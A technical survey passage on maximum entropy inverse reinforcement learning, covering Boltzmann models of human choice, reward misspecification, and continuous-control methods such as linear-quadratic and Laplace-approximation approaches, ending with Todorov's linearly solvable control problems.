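Flexible methods usually give estimates without valid confidence intervals. Putting an estimated policy straight into a formula for, say, a policy's return leaves a bias that can be large compared with the sampling error. Van der Laan and colleagues derive a correction that removes the main part of this bias. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that adapts its policy to a restricted set of actions. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 97.0% and 94.3% of runs, respectively. With smaller samples, coverage was between 90% and 94%.

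Van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 American survey, in which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days. The resulting change in return does not depend on which consistent reward one uses, and it was similar for all three discount factors they tried, between 0.38 and 0.41. (The change can be positive because this return leaves out the entropy bonus, so removing an option with a low reward may raise it.)

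The rewards themselves were much less stable. With the reward for working without seeing a doctor fixed at zero, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing one on the first day was 0.18 at γ = 0.90, with an interval that included zero, and 0.86 at γ = 0.99, with an interval that excluded it. Whether these patients appear to prefer staying at home therefore depends on a discount factor that the analyst has to assume.

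The ambiguity is worse when the reward can change over time, because v can then take a different value in every state at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, look for the simplest reward that explains the policy. One of their methods finds a reward that changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the end, extending each interval until no single reward can explain the policy, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the minimum number of changes in polynomial time.

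The method found all five changes in simulated tasks on a 25-square grid when it was given the exact policy. When it estimated the policy from demonstrations, it needed eight million trajectories to find all five every time. It found an average of 3.5 changes with one million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000, because a noisy estimate of the policy is compatible with simpler rewards.

Their other method assumes that the reward at every step is a combination of a few unknown features. A matrix with each step's rewards as a column therefore has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. They learned rewards on an open grid and used them to predict behaviour on a grid with barriers. The average log-likelihood was −1.252, almost equal to the −1.250 with the true reward, while the 2008 maximum entropy method scored −1.324. The comparison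 favours the new method, because the older one learns a reward that cannot change over time. All the methods also received the demonstrator's exact policy, so the result is little evidence of how well rewards learned from a realistic number of demonstrations would transfer.

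## Soft-optimal choice as a model of people

Results about which rewards can be inferred from a policy assume that the demonstrator is exactly soft-optimal. No person is, so a reward learned from human demonstrations also depends on how people's behavior differs from the model.

### Luce's rule and the logit model

The exponential form is older than inverse reinforcement learning. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Each option then has a positive desirability v, and

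P(i) = v(i) / Σⱼ v(j).

Setting v(i) = exp(r(i)) gives the Luce–Shepard rule. Roboticists apply this rule to trajectories and call the result Boltzmann rationality, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues explain in *LESS is More* (2020).

Economists derived the same formula, the logit model, in a different way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. People in these models make no mistakes, because the Gumbel-distributed term added to each action's value is a real reward that the person knows and the observer does not. The expected value of this extra reward for a chosen action is −α log π(a | s). Averaged over the person's choices, it equals the entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would value entropy for its own sake.

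### Three rules with one name

Researchers use "Boltzmann-rational" for three different rules. The example below uses α = 1 and no discounting. A commuter can take the bus home, with a return of 0, or walk. Half the time the evening stays dry, and the walker can then choose between two paths, each with a return of 1. Otherwise it rains, and the only path has a return of −1.

| Rule | Probability is proportional to | Probability of walking |
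|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | exp(Q⋆(s, a)/α) | 50.0% |
| Soft value (causal model) | exp(Q(s, a)/α) | 58.6% |
| Whole trajectory (trajectory model) | exp(return/α) × chance of the outcomes | 74.4% |

Walking and taking the bus have the same optimal value. The causal model adds a bonus for having a choice of paths on dry evenings. The trajectory model adds the same bonus but also predicts that 94% of walks will be dry.

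*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the name for the optimal-value rule and treats the causal model separately. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses it for the causal model. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) uses it for the exponential weighting of trajectories. Laidlaw and Dragan add that the causal model's policy produces this weighting, but this is true only when transitions are deterministic.

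### What the model assumes about mistakes

Under all three rules, mistakes that lose a lot of value are rare. In the action-based rules, an action's odds fall by a factor of e for each additional α of value lost. In the causal model, that loss includes entropy bonuses. If the bus had a return of 0.2, taking it would be optimal, but the causal model would still predict walking on 54% of evenings.

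The model also assumes that mistakes are independent over time, so given the current state, the probability of an action does not depend on what the person did before. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. With a known reward, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day. If the reward is unknown, the model attributes the habit to a preference for route A. Each trip counts as new evidence, so the inferred preference grows with every repetition.

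The standard model also uses one temperature for all states. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets the temperature vary by state, since people may be more error-prone in some situations than in others. This makes the model more realistic but the reward harder to infer, because behaviour in one environment depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. Suppose a driver picks the faster of two roads 73% of the time near home and 60% of the time in an unfamiliar city, where the time saved is the same. The log odds are 1.0 and 0.4. These choices fit equally well with a driver who cares 40% as much about time in the city and with one whose temperature is 2.5 times as high there.

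### Duplicate actions

Suppose a person at a fork can go left or right. Each way has one path home, and the returns are equal, so the model predicts each direction half the time. Now replace the path on the right with ten identical copies. The person has gained nothing, but if one path has value q, the soft value of the state on the right becomes

log(10 exp(q)) = q + log 10 ≈ q + 2.3.

The model now predicts that the person will go right on 10/11 (91%) of trips. If the person still goes left half the time, the model can fit this only by giving the paths on the right a reward 2.3 lower. The optimal-value rule avoids this error at the fork, because the maximum over ten copies is the same as over one, but makes the same error when all the copies are available in a single state.

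The problem comes from Luce's assumption, which keeps the odds between the left path and each copy even, no matter how many copies there are. A modeller can create copies by accident, for instance by dividing steering angles more finely in some states than in others.

Bobu and colleagues' repair makes similar trajectories share their probability. Their model, LESS, is

p(τ) ∝ exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′),

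where the similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls with the distance between them. Ten exact copies therefore have the same total weight as one path. Minimising KL divergence subject to feature matching gives the same formula if the reference distribution weights each trajectory by one over its total similarity.

Bobu and colleagues tested LESS against the Boltzmann model on 77 people recruited online. A control group of 40 chose between two mirror-image routes around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 had the same choice with two more routes of equal length on the right. In this group, 41% went left, where the Boltzmann model predicts 23% and LESS predicts 47.5%. Bobu and colleagues report a significant difference from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) and no significant difference from the LESS prediction. But their test treats the control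 group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the Boltzmann prediction, so the result favours LESS but is not conclusive.

LESS improved reward inference in only some cases. In simulations, each model inferred the reward better when the demonstrations came from that model. In a test with a robot arm, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a mug. With one demonstration and a small sample of alternative trajectories, the results from LESS usually depended less on which alternatives were sampled than those from the Boltzmann model. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model gave more consistent results.

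### Predicting players in a cooking game

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the assumption of independent mistakes on recordings of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Their alternative model assumes that a person picks a whole policy, with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, and then follows it. A forecaster starts with a distribution over policies and updates it after each of the person's actions. For two equally good routes, their starting distribution gives a 95% chance that someone who has taken route A four times will take it again, compared with 50% under the Boltzmann model.

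The models predicted each player's next action in games of about three minutes on three kitchen layouts. The reward was known. The Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing on any layout. The policy-based model did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, although it started each game with no human data.

Part of this gap arises because most of the recorded actions were players standing still. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, the Boltzmann model predicted better, but still not as well as the other two. They also set its temperature to 0.1, the highest value that still gave a reasonable return, instead of fitting it to the players. A fitted temperature could not have done worse than random guessing on the data used to fit it, because a very high temperature makes every action equally likely. The experiment is good evidence that people's errors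 are consistent over time, but it probably understates how well a fitted Boltzmann model would predict.

A wrong model of behaviour can sometimes still lead to a useful reward. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore go too far when they conclude that inferring the correct reward from behaviour is impossible if the model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known.

### When a wrong model still gives a useful reward

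*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with unlimited data, the reward inferred under the optimal-value rule has the right optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often. The demonstrator's action probabilities can otherwise be very different from the model's.

A learner that can't carry out an optimal policy needs more than this, because it has to compare imperfect ones. The same paper proves that the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the model is correct except perhaps for its temperature, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the corresponding result for the causal model. Two rewards rank all policies the same way only if, apart from potential shaping, one is a positive multiple of the other. Shaping does not affect a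 soft-optimal policy, and multiplying the reward by a positive constant has the same effect as dividing the temperature by that constant. So if the fitted reward ranks policies correctly, the demonstrator must have been soft-optimal for the true reward at some temperature. A demonstrator with a different discount factor or false beliefs about the transitions generally does not meet this condition.

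These theorems concern exact rankings, and a slightly wrong ranking might do little harm. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore study the size of the error. They find that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the reward. One reason is that the inferred values depend on logarithms of probabilities. If one person takes an action once in a thousand trips and another takes it once in a million, their behaviour differs on about 0.1% of trips, but the inferred values differ by 6.9.

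Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They do prove a negative result for continuous actions: for any set of demonstrations, some demonstrator is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in KL divergence and yet leads to a large error in θ. But this demonstrator is contrived, since its probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the data. If the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in θ, with curvature at least c, then

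E‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(demonstrator‖model)],

where θ̂ is the fitted list of weights and θ⋆ the true one. A better model of people then guarantees a smaller bound on the error.

The bound can be very loose. In a choice between two options that differ by one unit of a single feature, the curvature is p(1 − p). If the model ever gives one option a probability of 99%, c can be at most 0.0099, and the factor 2/c is at least 200. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount of 0.95 and a true one of 0.9, that bound is 80, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

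Their experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In small grids and a moon-landing game, the reward error grew gradually as they made simulated demonstrators more short-sighted or more mistaken about the effects of their actions. They also trained a network to imitate ten people, who tended to crash the lander because they misjudged gravity. The reward error fell as they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this network.

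Each of these experiments inferred only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so an error in the model can distort the result in many more ways. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what would happen with a neural network reward.

Large biases can cause serious errors in reward inference even in simple tasks. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares two learners on simulated demonstrators with known biases. One learner knows the type of bias, and the other always assumes Boltzmann rationality. The loss from wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality was far larger than the differences between types of bias. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

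### Demonstrators of differing skill

When demonstrators differ in skill, a natural extension is to fit one shared reward and give less skilled people a higher temperature. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can fail badly if the temperatures are fixed in advance from each person's stated skill.

Their counterexample is a choice between two actions. An expert nearly always takes the better one, and several novices always take the worse one. Under the model, a person at any temperature takes the better action at least half the time. Each novice's choices are therefore weak evidence that the worse action is better, and enough novices outweigh the expert. If the expert has a temperature of 0.2 and takes the better action 99% of the time, five novices with a temperature of 1 are enough. Fitting the temperatures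 would not help, because a single novice with as many recorded choices as the expert would then outweigh the expert by being more consistent.

Kim and colleagues' own method makes no assumption about how errors are distributed. It requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. These limits are linear constraints, and adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards. If the two rewards in the counterexample add up to 1 and the expert's limit is 0.01, the worse action can appear better by at most about 0.01, however many novices there are. The method then chooses the reward in the set that maximises the demonstrators' average advantage over a poor baseline policy.

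They compared the two methods on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, using simulated demonstrators who each knew between one and all 20 portals. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy's return falls below the best possible return, both measured under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Number | Causal model | Feasible-reward-set method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.594 | 0.428 |
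| | 20 | 0.330 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one different portal | 1 | 0.564 | 0.389 |
| | 20 | 0.550 | 0.043 |

The feasible-reward-set method combined partial knowledge from different people, which the causal model barely did. However, Kim and colleagues gave every demonstrator a temperature of 1, so the experiment did not test temperatures matched to skill. They also capped the rewards, so the fitted reward could not grow to compensate for a temperature that was too high. The limits that the feasible-reward-set method relies on are rarely known in practice, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

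They also trained a small language model on demonstrations from five simulated users, each of whom knew one of five arithmetic tools. The feasible-reward-set method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the causal model. A constant reward would score 50%.

### Forecasts and preferences

All this evidence concerns whether people decide soft-optimally, but the maximum entropy derivation does not assume that they do. The causal model's worst-case guarantee covers any behaviour with the demonstrated feature averages, including habits and systematic errors. A forecaster who trusts only those averages therefore has good reason to use the model, however the demonstrator decides. The Overcooked result does not count against this argument, because Laidlaw and Dragan fixed the reward and temperature in advance and did not match any averages.

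The defence no longer applies when someone reads the fitted reward as what the person wants. At the fork with ten identical paths on the right, the fitted model correctly predicts that the person goes left half the time, but only by giving each path on the right a reward 2.3 lower than the left path. If nine of the ten close, the model predicts that the person will go left on 91% of trips, when the true figure is still 50%. A robot maximising this reward on the person's behalf would always go left, though the person has no such preference.

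Even a model that fits perfectly cannot be used to tell mistakes from choices made for reasons the observer could not see. Suppose two routes have values of 1 and 0, and a driver with α = 1 takes the higher-valued route 73% of the time. If the other trips are mistakes, a navigation app that always chose the higher-valued route would raise the driver's average value from 0.73 to 1. If the driver instead had good reasons that the observer could not see, as in the logit model, the driver's average is already 1.31, and the app would lower it to 1.

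## Continuous states and actions

Soft value iteration and the passes of the trajectory model both work through a list of states and actions. Steering angles and motor torques are continuous, so they can't be listed. The soft value becomes an integral, V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s, a)/α) da, and the partition function Z becomes an integral over all possible trajectories. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the trajectory model with an integral in place of the sum. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls Z the main computational challenge of the maximum entropy approach in large or continuous domains.

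One remedy is to divide the state space into a grid, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A robot arm with n joints has n angles and n angular velocities, so its state has 2n dimensions. With ten cells per dimension, two joints need 10,000 cells and seven joints need 10¹⁴. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun (2012) found a grid version of the 2008 method intractable for simulated arms with more than two links.

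### Entropy depends on the units

The entropy of a continuous action with density p is −∫ p(a) log p(a) da. Unlike the entropy of a discrete action, it can be negative, and it depends on the units used to measure the action. If a robot's step length is uniform between 0 and 0.5 metres, its entropy is log 0.5 = −0.69 when length is measured in metres and log 50 = 3.91 when it is measured in centimetres.

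Switching from metres to centimetres adds log 100 ≈ 4.61 to the entropy of every step under any policy. This has no effect on behaviour if all trajectories have the same length. But if the agent can choose when to stop, each step brings an additional bonus of 4.61α, which favours longer episodes just as a constant positive reward would.

A nonlinear change of units alters the predictions even when the length is fixed. Suppose drivers choose speeds between 50 and 100 km/h and the reward is the same at every speed. If the action is the speed, the model predicts that a third of drivers go slower than 67 km/h. If the action is the number of minutes per kilometre, it predicts that half of them do. Choosing the units therefore amounts to choosing a reference distribution for behaviour, which the modeller needs to justify.

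### Linear dynamics and quadratic rewards

The integrals have an exact solution in the setting that engineers call the linear-quadratic regulator. The next state is s′ = As + Ba + w, where A and B are known matrices and w is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The reward is

r(s, a) = −sᵀWs − aᵀRa,

where W penalises distance from a target state at zero and R penalises effort. This reward is linear in the products of pairs of state coordinates and pairs of action coordinates, so these products are the features and the entries of W and R are the weights.

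Suppose that V at the next step is −sᵀPs plus a constant. Then Q is quadratic in the action, exp(Q/α) has the shape of a Gaussian, and its integral has a known formula. Completing the square gives the matrices for the current step:

G = R + γBᵀPB, K = γG⁻¹BᵀPA, and new P = W + γAᵀPA − KᵀGK.

The recursion starts with P = 0 after the last step and works backwards. The soft-optimal action in state s is Gaussian with mean −Ks and covariance (α/2)G⁻¹. Each step needs a few matrix operations, whose running time grows roughly as the cube of the dimension instead of exponentially. Ziebart and colleagues gave this solution in 2010, although one line of their printed recursion leaves out R.

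The mean action −Ks is the action an ordinary optimal controller would take, and the temperature affects only the spread around it. For example, let a drone's position follow s′ = s + a + w, with W = R = α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The backward recursion for P gives 1, 1.474, 1.570 and 1.586, and converges to 1.588. A drone one metre from its target then moves 0.59 metres towards it on average, with a standard deviation of 0.45 metres. At α = 0.01, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.045 metres.

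In the causal model, the noise w changes only the constant in V, so the policy is the same in calm and gusty air. The trajectory model is again too optimistic, as if the drone could count on helpful gusts. With α = γ = 1 and noise of variance σ², it replaces P by P/(1 + 2σ²P) in the formulas for G, K and the new P, so it penalises drift less in gustier air.

The linear-quadratic problem has a known exact solution, so it is also a useful test for approximate methods. Soft-optimal policies are usually not Gaussian, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR*, trained a neural network policy that can represent a very wide range of distributions. On a five-dimensional linear-quadratic task with a known reward, the policy's means and covariances were close to the exact ones at temperatures from 0.1 to 5.

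### The helicopter test

Ziebart and colleagues tested the linear-quadratic version on a simulated helicopter with linearised, noisy dynamics. They generated five demonstrations of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering. They fitted the causal model and maximum margin planning to these demonstrations, computed the optimal controller for each learned reward, and evaluated both controllers under the original reward.

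Maximum margin planning produced a poor controller. As with the inconsistent commuter, no reward made the demonstrated features optimal. The causal model's controller did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

The form of the policy explains how the controller can outperform the demonstrator. Feature matching gives the fitted soft-optimal policy the same expected return as the demonstrator, and this policy adds independent Gaussian noise to the actions of the optimal controller for the learned reward. Removing the noise leaves the average path unchanged and reduces the variation around it, so it cannot increase any quadratic penalty, which is a stronger guarantee than Abbeel and Ng's.

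The guarantee requires linear dynamics, a quadratic reward and exact feature matching. The helicopter demonstrations suited it very well, because they came from a linear controller with added noise. The test is good evidence that the method tolerates random errors, but little evidence of how well it would handle a human pilot's systematic errors.

People's movements can still be close enough to linear-quadratic for forecasting. *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation* (Monfort, Liu and Ziebart, 2015) models hand movements recorded by a depth camera. The state contains the hand's position, velocity and acceleration in three dimensions, plus a constant that allows linear terms in the reward. A separate penalty applies to the distance from the target at the last step. Given the start of a movement, Bayes' rule gives the probability of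 each target, activity type and duration, much as it did for taxi destinations. The matrices depend only on the activity type, target and duration, so the program can compute them once and reuse them, which matters for a robot that must respond in time.

### Expanding the reward around a demonstration

A quadratic reward cannot describe a room with obstacles, where going round a table on either side is better than going through it. Levine and Koltun's method keeps the mathematics tractable by treating the reward as quadratic only near each demonstration. It assumes deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps T, so the starting state and the actions determine the trajectory.

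Let u be the list of all the demonstrated actions, with d numbers in total, and let r(u) be the total reward they earn. With α = 1, the trajectory model gives u the density

p(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ.

Let g be the gradient of r at u and H its Hessian. For another list of actions ũ = u + x, the second-order expansion is

r(u + x) ≈ r(u) + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx.

Put this into the integral. The factor exp(r(u)) then cancels, and completing the square in what remains gives

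gᵀx + ½xᵀHx = ½(x + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(x + H⁻¹g) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

If −H is positive definite, meaning that the approximated reward curves downwards in every direction, the integral is that of a Gaussian. It equals (2π)^(d/2) |−H|^(−1/2) exp(−½gᵀH⁻¹g), where |−H| is a determinant. Therefore

log p(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

This is a Laplace approximation. The quadratic peaks at u − H⁻¹g, where it is higher than at u by −½gᵀH⁻¹g. The first term is therefore minus the reward the demonstrator could still have gained through small adjustments. The determinant term favours rewards with a steep peak; without it, a reward of zero everywhere would fit perfectly.

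For a single action with reward −(k/2)(u − c)², the gradient is −k(u − c) and the Hessian is −k. The formula gives

log p(u) = −(k/2)(u − c)² + ½ log k − ½ log 2π,

which is exactly the log density of a Gaussian with mean c and variance 1/k. It is exact because the reward is quadratic. If the demonstrated actions typically miss c by 0.5, the best k is 1/0.5² = 4. If they never miss, k grows without limit, as the weights did for the driver who always took the same road.

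When the reward is linear in θ, g and H are too. The approximate log likelihood is then concave in θ wherever −H is positive definite, so local maxima are not a problem there. However, the initial weights may place a demonstration in a valley of the reward, where the formula does not apply. To avoid this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature with zero gradient and a Hessian of minus the identity. They double its weight until −H is positive definite for every demonstration, then gradually force that weight back to zero during the optimisation.

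### What the local approximation leaves out

The formula uses only the shape of the reward near the demonstration, so the demonstration only has to be good enough that small changes would not have improved it much. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route.

Suppose a driver passes a parked van on the left. Under the current weights, the best path on the right has a return 5 units higher and an equally steep peak. The exact model gives the driver's path about 1/149 of the density that the local formula does, so exact fitting would change the weights to make the right side less attractive. That change would be wrong if the driver never considered the right side. But if the driver was avoiding a pedestrian there, the local method would miss the evidence that the right side was worse. The local method therefore learns less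 than an exact method from demonstrators who compare all the options.

The features must also be differentiable, which makes it difficult to include sudden penalties, such as one for touching a wall. Even with a learned reward, someone has to choose which side of the van the robot should start from in a new scene and find a good path for local optimisation to refine.

A related method expands the reward around the best trajectory for the current weights instead of the demonstration. This requires a planner but gives a policy that can generate samples. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a draft textbook chapter, uses a self-driving car to show the method's weakness. The sampled paths spread sideways roughly as the square root of time, regardless of the road's boundaries, because the best path never touches them. Recomputing the approximation after every sampled step keeps the paths within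 the boundaries and makes them settle into two lanes, but the running time then grows as T². *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) uses the same kind of expansion in a controller with a known cost. It uses a Gaussian integral for the partition function and derives both single-peak and multi-peak versions.

### Computing the likelihood in linear time

Solving for H⁻¹g directly takes time proportional to the cube of d, so doubling the length of a demonstration makes the computation take eight times as long. Levine and Koltun reduce this time by using the order of events. The reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, and an action affects later rewards only through the states that follow. One backward pass along the demonstration is therefore enough to compute g.

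For H, they ignore the second derivatives of the dynamics, which amounts to replacing the dynamics near the demonstration with a linear approximation. Each step then has its own matrices A, B, W and R, and a version of the linear-quadratic recursion with added linear terms gives the likelihood. The running time grows in proportion to T. In their experiments, the results were similar with and without this shortcut. (Levine and Koltun later corrected the indexing of the paper's equation for how states depend on earlier actions.)

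### Robot arms and driving styles

In the robot-arm experiments, the demonstrator applied a torque to each joint of a simulated arm. The reward had a peak at the centre of the workspace, four pits around it, and a penalty on squared torque. Levine and Koltun increased the number of links from two to eight; the eight-link arm has a 16-dimensional state. The quality of the learned rewards did not fall noticeably, and computing time grew moderately. Another method, which learned a value function directly, needed exponentially more time because it divided the actions into a grid.

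Levine and Koltun used a simpler task, moving a point around a plane, to test whether their method could learn from demonstrations that were only locally optimal. It converged to the correct policy, while the 2008 method and the value-function method did not, even with 64 demonstrations. They measured success on globally optimal paths from new starting points, so their method had learned the reward well beyond the demonstrated paths. This generalisation was easier because the features covered the whole plane and could represent the true reward.

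They also recorded 13-second examples of people driving a simulated car in three styles. The reward was a nonlinear function of speed, position in the lane and proximity to other cars. The table compares paths generated from the learned rewards with human driving not used in training. "Close" means within two car lengths.

| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Time close behind a car (s) | Time close in front of a car (s) |
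|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgating | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The three styles are easy to tell apart, though the learned tailgater drives 15% slower than the human one. The drivers' true rewards are not available, so the comparison can show only that the learned behaviour is similar to theirs.

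### Sampled neighbours

Another approach replaces the integral with a finite set of trajectories τₖ that includes the demonstration τᴱ:

p(τᴱ) = exp(θ·φ(τᴱ)) / Σₖ exp(θ·φ(τₖ)).

Fitting θ is then as easy as fitting a model of a choice among listed options. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) used this idea to learn rewards for robotic grasping, with an ℓ₁ penalty to select features. The demonstrations need only be locally optimal.

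In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) derived the formula from path-integral control theory, assuming that noisier controls are penalized less. They tested it on a point moving in a plane, with one demonstration and 50 trajectories sampled by perturbing it. After each fit, they added the best trajectory for the current reward to the set. The estimates improved over the iterations, but Aghasadeghi and Bretl described the results as preliminary and did not compare the method with others.

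The fitted reward depends on which trajectories are in the set. A demonstration can look excellent beside 50 clumsy variations of itself when the set is missing a much better path. A plain sum also gives extra influence to regions with many samples. Approximating the integral requires dividing each trajectory's weight by the density with which the sampler produces it. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) does this with neural network rewards and a sampler trained alongside them.

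*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) replaces random perturbations with planned trajectories. The method repeatedly plans a trajectory for the current reward, compares it with the demonstration and adjusts the weights. It accepts an adjustment only if the next planned trajectory is closer to the demonstration in features or in cost. Early plans are informative because they tend to go straight through obstacles, which small variations of a good path would never do.

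On a simulated seven-joint arm, the method used 14 sampled trajectories, while Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method used 55 and an early version of Kalakrishnan's used 20. Under the true cost function, the cost of its path was 14% above the optimum, compared with 18% for Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method. The early version of Kalakrishnan's method left the arm almost still. When the obstacles and target were moved, the method's path had twice the optimal cost. The only demonstration came from a planner with known weights, so the test did not include human error.

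In the arm experiment, the sum included only the demonstration and the latest planned trajectory. Two trajectories cannot approximate an integral over all possible movements. The method is therefore less like a probability model of behaviour than like maximum margin planning, which also moves the weights away from the features of the current best plan.

### Paths on a graph

In *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015) argue that the important preferences in robot manipulation are often coarse, such as which side to approach an object from. Their method builds a graph by sampling 210,000 configurations of a seven-joint arm, mostly near the straight line from start to goal, and linking each to its 15 nearest neighbours. It replaces each demonstration with a similar path through the graph and fits the discrete maximum entropy model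 on the graph. A local optimiser then uses the learned reward to smooth the paths.

In the hardest task, the arm had to carry a cup upright without passing over a laptop or other electronic devices. Four people provided about 50 demonstrations per task, and the researchers held back 30% of them for testing.

| Source of the path | Points in collision | Average tilt of the cup | Points above electronics |
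|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.7% | 7.4° | 2.1% |
| Standard planner, no learned reward | 12.9% | 18.2° | 17.3% |
| Best graph path, not smoothed | 12.8% | 9.9° | 11.1% |
| Random paths, optimised | 4.5% | 5.5° | 3.1% |
| Sampled graph paths, optimised | 4.0% | 5.3° | 1.2% |

After local optimisation, the graph paths kept the cup more upright than people did. Random starting paths did nearly as well when optimised with the learned reward, so the graph mattered more for learning the reward than for using it.

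Byravan and colleagues also tried to learn the reward without a graph, by matching the features of locally optimised paths to those of the demonstrations. This did not converge, even when they started from the reward that the graph method had learned. They expect Levine and Koltun's method to have similar difficulties, but did not test this. The two methods fail in different ways. A local optimiser's path can jump from one side of an obstacle to the other after a small change in the weights. Levine and Koltun's method computes the likelihood at the demonstration, so it never runs a planner during learning.

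## Linearly solvable problems and control as inference

The trajectory model is accurate for an agent that can change its transition probabilities by incurring a control cost. Todorov introduced these control problems in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* as a class of MDPs that are unusually easy to solve because planning reduces to a linear equation. Inferring costs from behaviour in this class requires no planning.

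### Paying to change the odds

In Todorov's problem, the controller directly picks a distribution u(s′ | s) over next states instead of choosing an action. The system has passive dynamics p(s′ | s), which describe what happens if the controller does nothing, and u can be any distribution that avoids transitions impossible under p. In each state, the controller incurs a state cost q(s) ≥ 0, plus KL(u‖p) for departing from the passive dynamics.

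Todorov's lecture slides *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2014) illustrate the trade-off with a fair coin. Suppose heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. Leaving the coin alone has an expected cost of 0.5, and forcing it to land tails every time costs log 2, or 0.69. The best choice is to lower the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38.

Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from s until the task ends. The Bellman equation is

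v(s) = min_u [q(s) + Σₛ′ u(s′ | s) (log(u(s′ | s)/p(s′ | s)) + v(s′))].

Define z(s) = exp(−v(s)) and G(s) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) z(s′). Replacing v(s′) by −log z(s′) turns the expression in brackets into

q(s) − log G(s) + KL(u‖pz/G).

Only the divergence depends on u, and its minimum is zero. Therefore

u⋆(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) z(s′)/G(s), and z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) z(s′).

The equation for z is linear, and the final costs determine z in the states where the task ends. Discounting makes the equation nonlinear by replacing z(s′) with z(s′)^γ.

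*Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes two useful consequences of linearity. First, if two tasks differ only in their final costs, a weighted sum of their z functions solves a third task whose final z values are the same weighted sum of theirs. Second, z(s) equals the average of exp(−total cost) over runs of the uncontrolled system from s. A learner can therefore estimate the optimal cost by observing the uncontrolled system, although this is slow if low-cost trajectories are rare.

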